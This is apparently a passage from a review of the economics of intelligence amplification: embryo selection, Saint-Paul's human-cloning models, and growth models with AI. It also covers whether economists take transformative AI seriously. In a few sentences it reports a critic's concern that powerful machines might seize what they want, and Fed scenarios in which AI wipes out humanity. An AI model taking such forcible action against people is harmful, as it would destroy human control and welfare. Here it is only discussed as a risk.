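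Some of these results bear on enhancement, although the studies were not about it. *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories* (2026) reports that people with high and low genetic scores for education earn about the same when they start work, but a gap opens later. Adjusting for their parents' scores shrinks the gap by about 71 per cent. A selected embryo would get only the direct effect of its own genes, which might be closer to the remaining 29 per cent.

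Theory is scarcer than data in this field. *Genetic Endowments, Income Dynamics, and Wealth Accumulation Over the Lifecycle* notes that research on how genes and environments interact typically lacks economic models, and offers one that covers work, saving and investment. Small changes could often extend such models to include enhancement. For example, Rustichini and colleagues model the genetic variants a child inherits from each parent as a random draw. An economist could represent embryo selection by replacing that single draw with the best of ten draws.

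A few growth models also include genes. In *Population Genetics and Economic Growth*, people have genomes that affect their productivity, and they marry, work, save and decide how many children to have. *Genetics, Family Structure, and Economic Growth* presents a theory in which greater inequality raises birth rates and slows growth for a time. Collins, in *Economic growth and evolution*, describes an extension of a model by Oded Galor and Omer Moav, who asked whether natural selection helped set off the Industrial Revolution. In the Galor-Moav model, some people inherit a preference for having many children, and others for having fewer, better-educated ones. In this literature, a population's genes change over many generations as people marry and have children, without anyone directing the process.

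### The economics of cloning

Three web searches and one search of a preprint archive found very few theoretical papers on deliberate enhancement. The searches covered genetic enhancement, embryo selection, designer babies and cloning, but not cognitive drugs or brain–computer interfaces, so the grade of "missing" is less certain for those two.

The closest match was a series of papers that the French economist Gilles Saint-Paul wrote in the years after Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. In *The Economics of Human Cloning* (2001), Saint-Paul treated a clone as an investment. He argued that a market for clones would arise if the person who was cloned could collect a large enough share of the clone's income.

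Saint-Paul (2002), in *Economic Aspects of Human Cloning and Reprogenetics*, expected that share to be small, but thought it might be enough if the clone earned a great deal. Suppose a clone will earn $1 million a year between the ages of 25 and 65. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those earnings are worth about $5.1 million at birth. An investor who could collect 5 per cent of them could spend about $250,000 on producing and raising the child. For a clone who earned $50,000 a year, the same share would be worth only about $13,000. Investors in the model therefore clone only the most talented people. Women with the lowest earning power bear the clones, because surrogacy pays them more than other work.

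The long-run result depends on who has children. If fertility is unrelated to ability, and natural children are on average as able as their parents' generation, everybody eventually has the highest ability and inequality disappears. If less able people have more children, society splits into a caste of very able cloned workers and a caste of less able people who give birth to them. Saint-Paul also considered couples who might prefer a clone of the abler partner to a natural child, which is closer to the choice embryo-screening companies now offer.

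Times Higher Education reported that Saint-Paul meant to provoke debate and accepted that his scenario might never happen. A version of the work still appeared in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2003. An earlier version let wages and the return on capital change as capital accumulated, which made it fairly close to a growth model. But its main results concern the distribution of ability and income, and it covers much less about how fast an economy with many clones would grow.

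Other writing on enhancement mostly comes from outside economics or does not address growth. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, published in a policy journal, starts from the importance of human capital to economies and science, but its best-known calculations are of IQ points. Anomaly, a philosopher, points out that economists typically treat children as private goods, which parents have for their own benefit. He argues that children are also public goods, because their abilities and behaviour affect everyone else. If so, parents may spend less on enhancement than would be best for society. They may also spend too much if enhancement only gives their children an advantage over others.

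Economists who discuss enhancement tend to discuss fairness. Acemoglu, a leading economist of automation, wrote about designer babies in The Manila Times (July 2026). He fears that billionaires will entrench their economic privileges by adding biological ones while other people lose their jobs to AI. He would require stricter testing than for drugs and vaccines, ban private sales of heritable gene editing, and make any edit that proves safe and beneficial available to all. He considers this problem more manageable than AI because medicine already has respected regulators and AI has no equivalent. The article doesn't estimate how enhancement would affect output.

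### Models that include both routes

A few models compare AI that works alone with AI that helps people. Ide and Talamàs compare their effects on wages, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, has compared their effects on growth. RAND's researchers simulated 2025 to 2045 in two imaginary worlds. In "Tool World", AI consists of specialised systems that make people more productive. In "Agent World", AI can act on its own and copy itself. They found that embracing agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. The comparison leaves out biological enhancement, since the tools in Tool World make people more productive without changing their brains.

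Economists could add intelligence amplification to a growth model without much difficulty. Trammell and Korinek write output as a function of *AK* and *BL*, where *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each is. Greater ability would raise *B*. If machines stay the same and workers' pay reflects what they add to output, a small percentage rise in *B* increases output by that percentage multiplied by labour's share of income. A 5 per cent gain in ability would therefore raise output by 3 per cent if workers received 60 per cent of income, but by only 0.5 per cent if automation had cut their share to 10 per cent.

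A useful model would also have to include the cost of enhancement, the twenty-year delay, and the possibility that enhanced people speed up AI research. The search found no such model, although economists already have nearly all the parts.

### Do economists take advanced AI seriously?

Some critics think that economists have neglected advanced AI as well. In August 2025 an AI safety researcher argued that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about it. According to the researcher, students learn to divide inputs into labour and capital, and they class AI as capital, like moulding machines, because it is not human. An AI that could found companies and learn new jobs would behave more like labour. Students also learn to expect markets to settle, but the market for AI that could do all human work might keep expanding. Such AI would find new things to do as its numbers grew, as a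 human workforce does, and it would get cheaper as firms made more of it, as products do.

The critic also argued that measured growth can stay modest during an upheaval, for instance if a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps everything else expensive. The critic added that economics courses concentrate on trade that benefits both sides, which distracts students from the possibility that powerful machines would take what they wanted instead of trading for it.

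Economists have good answers to part of this. A market can stay in equilibrium while prices and quantities change very quickly. In Trammell and Korinek's models, the interest rate always matches the return on machines, even when growth explodes. Growiec's framework already groups AI with human thinking instead of with machinery. The point about force is harder to answer because standard growth models assume that people keep control of the machines they own. Growiec and Prettner are among the few economists who have written about AI causing human extinction.

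*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on another reply from the profession's defenders, that economists don't expect AI to become so capable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, skilled forecasters and members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026. The experts' disagreement about AI's effects came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress.

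That finding suggests that the critics are right to look for the source of the dispute in economics, but it does not suggest that economists are wrong. Economists were not unusually dismissive either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median member of every group, including employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2 per cent over the medium run.

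Another critic claimed in April 2026 that probably fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously. That is clearly too low, since Trammell and Korinek alone cite well over a dozen who have written about machines that replace human labour, including the Nobel laureates William Nordhaus and Joseph Stiglitz. The critic partly blamed a 2024 paper in which Acemoglu estimated that AI would add very little to output over ten years. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, quotes Acemoglu's conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" and contrasts it with Brynjolfsson's expectation of massive gains. Economists in the discussion replied that the profession had doubts before Acemoglu's paper, which reflected those doubts more than it caused them.

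A much-cited counterexample comes from the Dallas Fed, another branch of the central bank. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr drew several possible paths for American income per person up to 2050. In one, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In another, they wipe out humanity and income falls to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either and preferred a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would leave income about 3 per cent higher. The 0.3 points came from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range. Goldman's median of 1.5 points would raise income by about 16 per cent, and its top figure of 3 points by about 34 per cent.

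Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, made the opposite criticism, calling the chart fan fiction because no model or data lay behind its two extreme lines. He is right about the lines, so the chart shows only that some central bank economists were willing to mention the possibility, not that they had studied it. One economist argued that there is little to study, because there is nothing to allocate if everyone is dead, and a world without scarcity is too unfamiliar to model. But much of the work on transformative AI concerns the years before either outcome, when some things have become abundant and others are still scarce.

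Courses are better evidence of lasting interest. By the summer of 2025, Stanford had a course on the economics of transformative AI, mainly for graduate students, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, had offered one too.

The largest public sign of interest came on 13 July 2026, when Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and METR researcher Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and steer it towards complementing people. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to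 Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). One was Tyler Cowen, whom the critic of August 2025 had accused of not understanding the concern.

Some of the signatories may not expect such a transformation. The statement says only that AI "may" and "could" do these things, and Axios reports that the organisers won broad agreement by keeping it short and vague. Acemoglu signed because he wants developers to stop trying to replace people. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be steering a technology before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine.

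The statement is also an admission that the research is still insufficient. Fortune (2026) took it to mean that the profession is "flying blind", and Brynjolfsson said that AI was advancing far faster than economists' understanding of its effects. The statement supports grading the amount of work on transformative AI as "small" at least as much as it refutes the charge of neglect. It asks for AI that complements human abilities but does not mention raising those abilities.

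### Why enhancement gets so little attention

The simplest explanation for the lack of research on intelligence amplification is that economists have nothing large to measure. The first child from an embryo selected on several traits is about six, so earnings data will not exist until the 2040s. The likely effects of today's methods on national output are also tiny. This explains the lack of empirical work better than the lack of theory, because economists have modelled superintelligence without any data on it, and Saint-Paul modelled human cloning although no human had been cloned.

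Long delays also discourage research, though economists do study pensions, early education and climate change, whose effects take decades to appear. Discounting reduces the present value of a distant benefit but doesn't eliminate it. The prospect of AI makes the delay matter more, because an economist who expects machines to do most work by 2045 has little reason to ask what enhanced workers would earn then.

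The history of eugenics probably puts some economists off. Irving Fisher, one of the best-known American economists of the early twentieth century, helped found the American Eugenics Society. Faster, Please! mentions critics who think embryo scoring is moving towards a modern form of eugenics. Benjamin and colleagues end their review by discussing the ethical and communication problems of genetic research. Leading economics journals do now publish papers on genes and income, but economists may be more reluctant to estimate what a country would gain by changing its people's genes, because a large estimate could look like a recommendation.

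Publication incentives also discourage economists from studying intelligence amplification. Top journals favour papers that use data to isolate cause and effect, and a young economist who needs a permanent post takes a risk by modelling a technology that may never work. Transformative AI faced the same obstacle until recently, but it became easier to study once AI companies had widely used products, published data on them and hired economists. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a chief economist, both of whom signed the July statement, and Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. Embryo-screening companies are much smaller, and the children born from embryos they screened are too young to have careers to analyse.

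Economists therefore seem to have studied enhancement so little mainly because it has had no large effects to measure, and the incentives discourage them further. If that is right, they would take it up quickly after a method produced a large and visible gain. For embryo selection, that would be about two decades too late to forecast the effects on the first generation.
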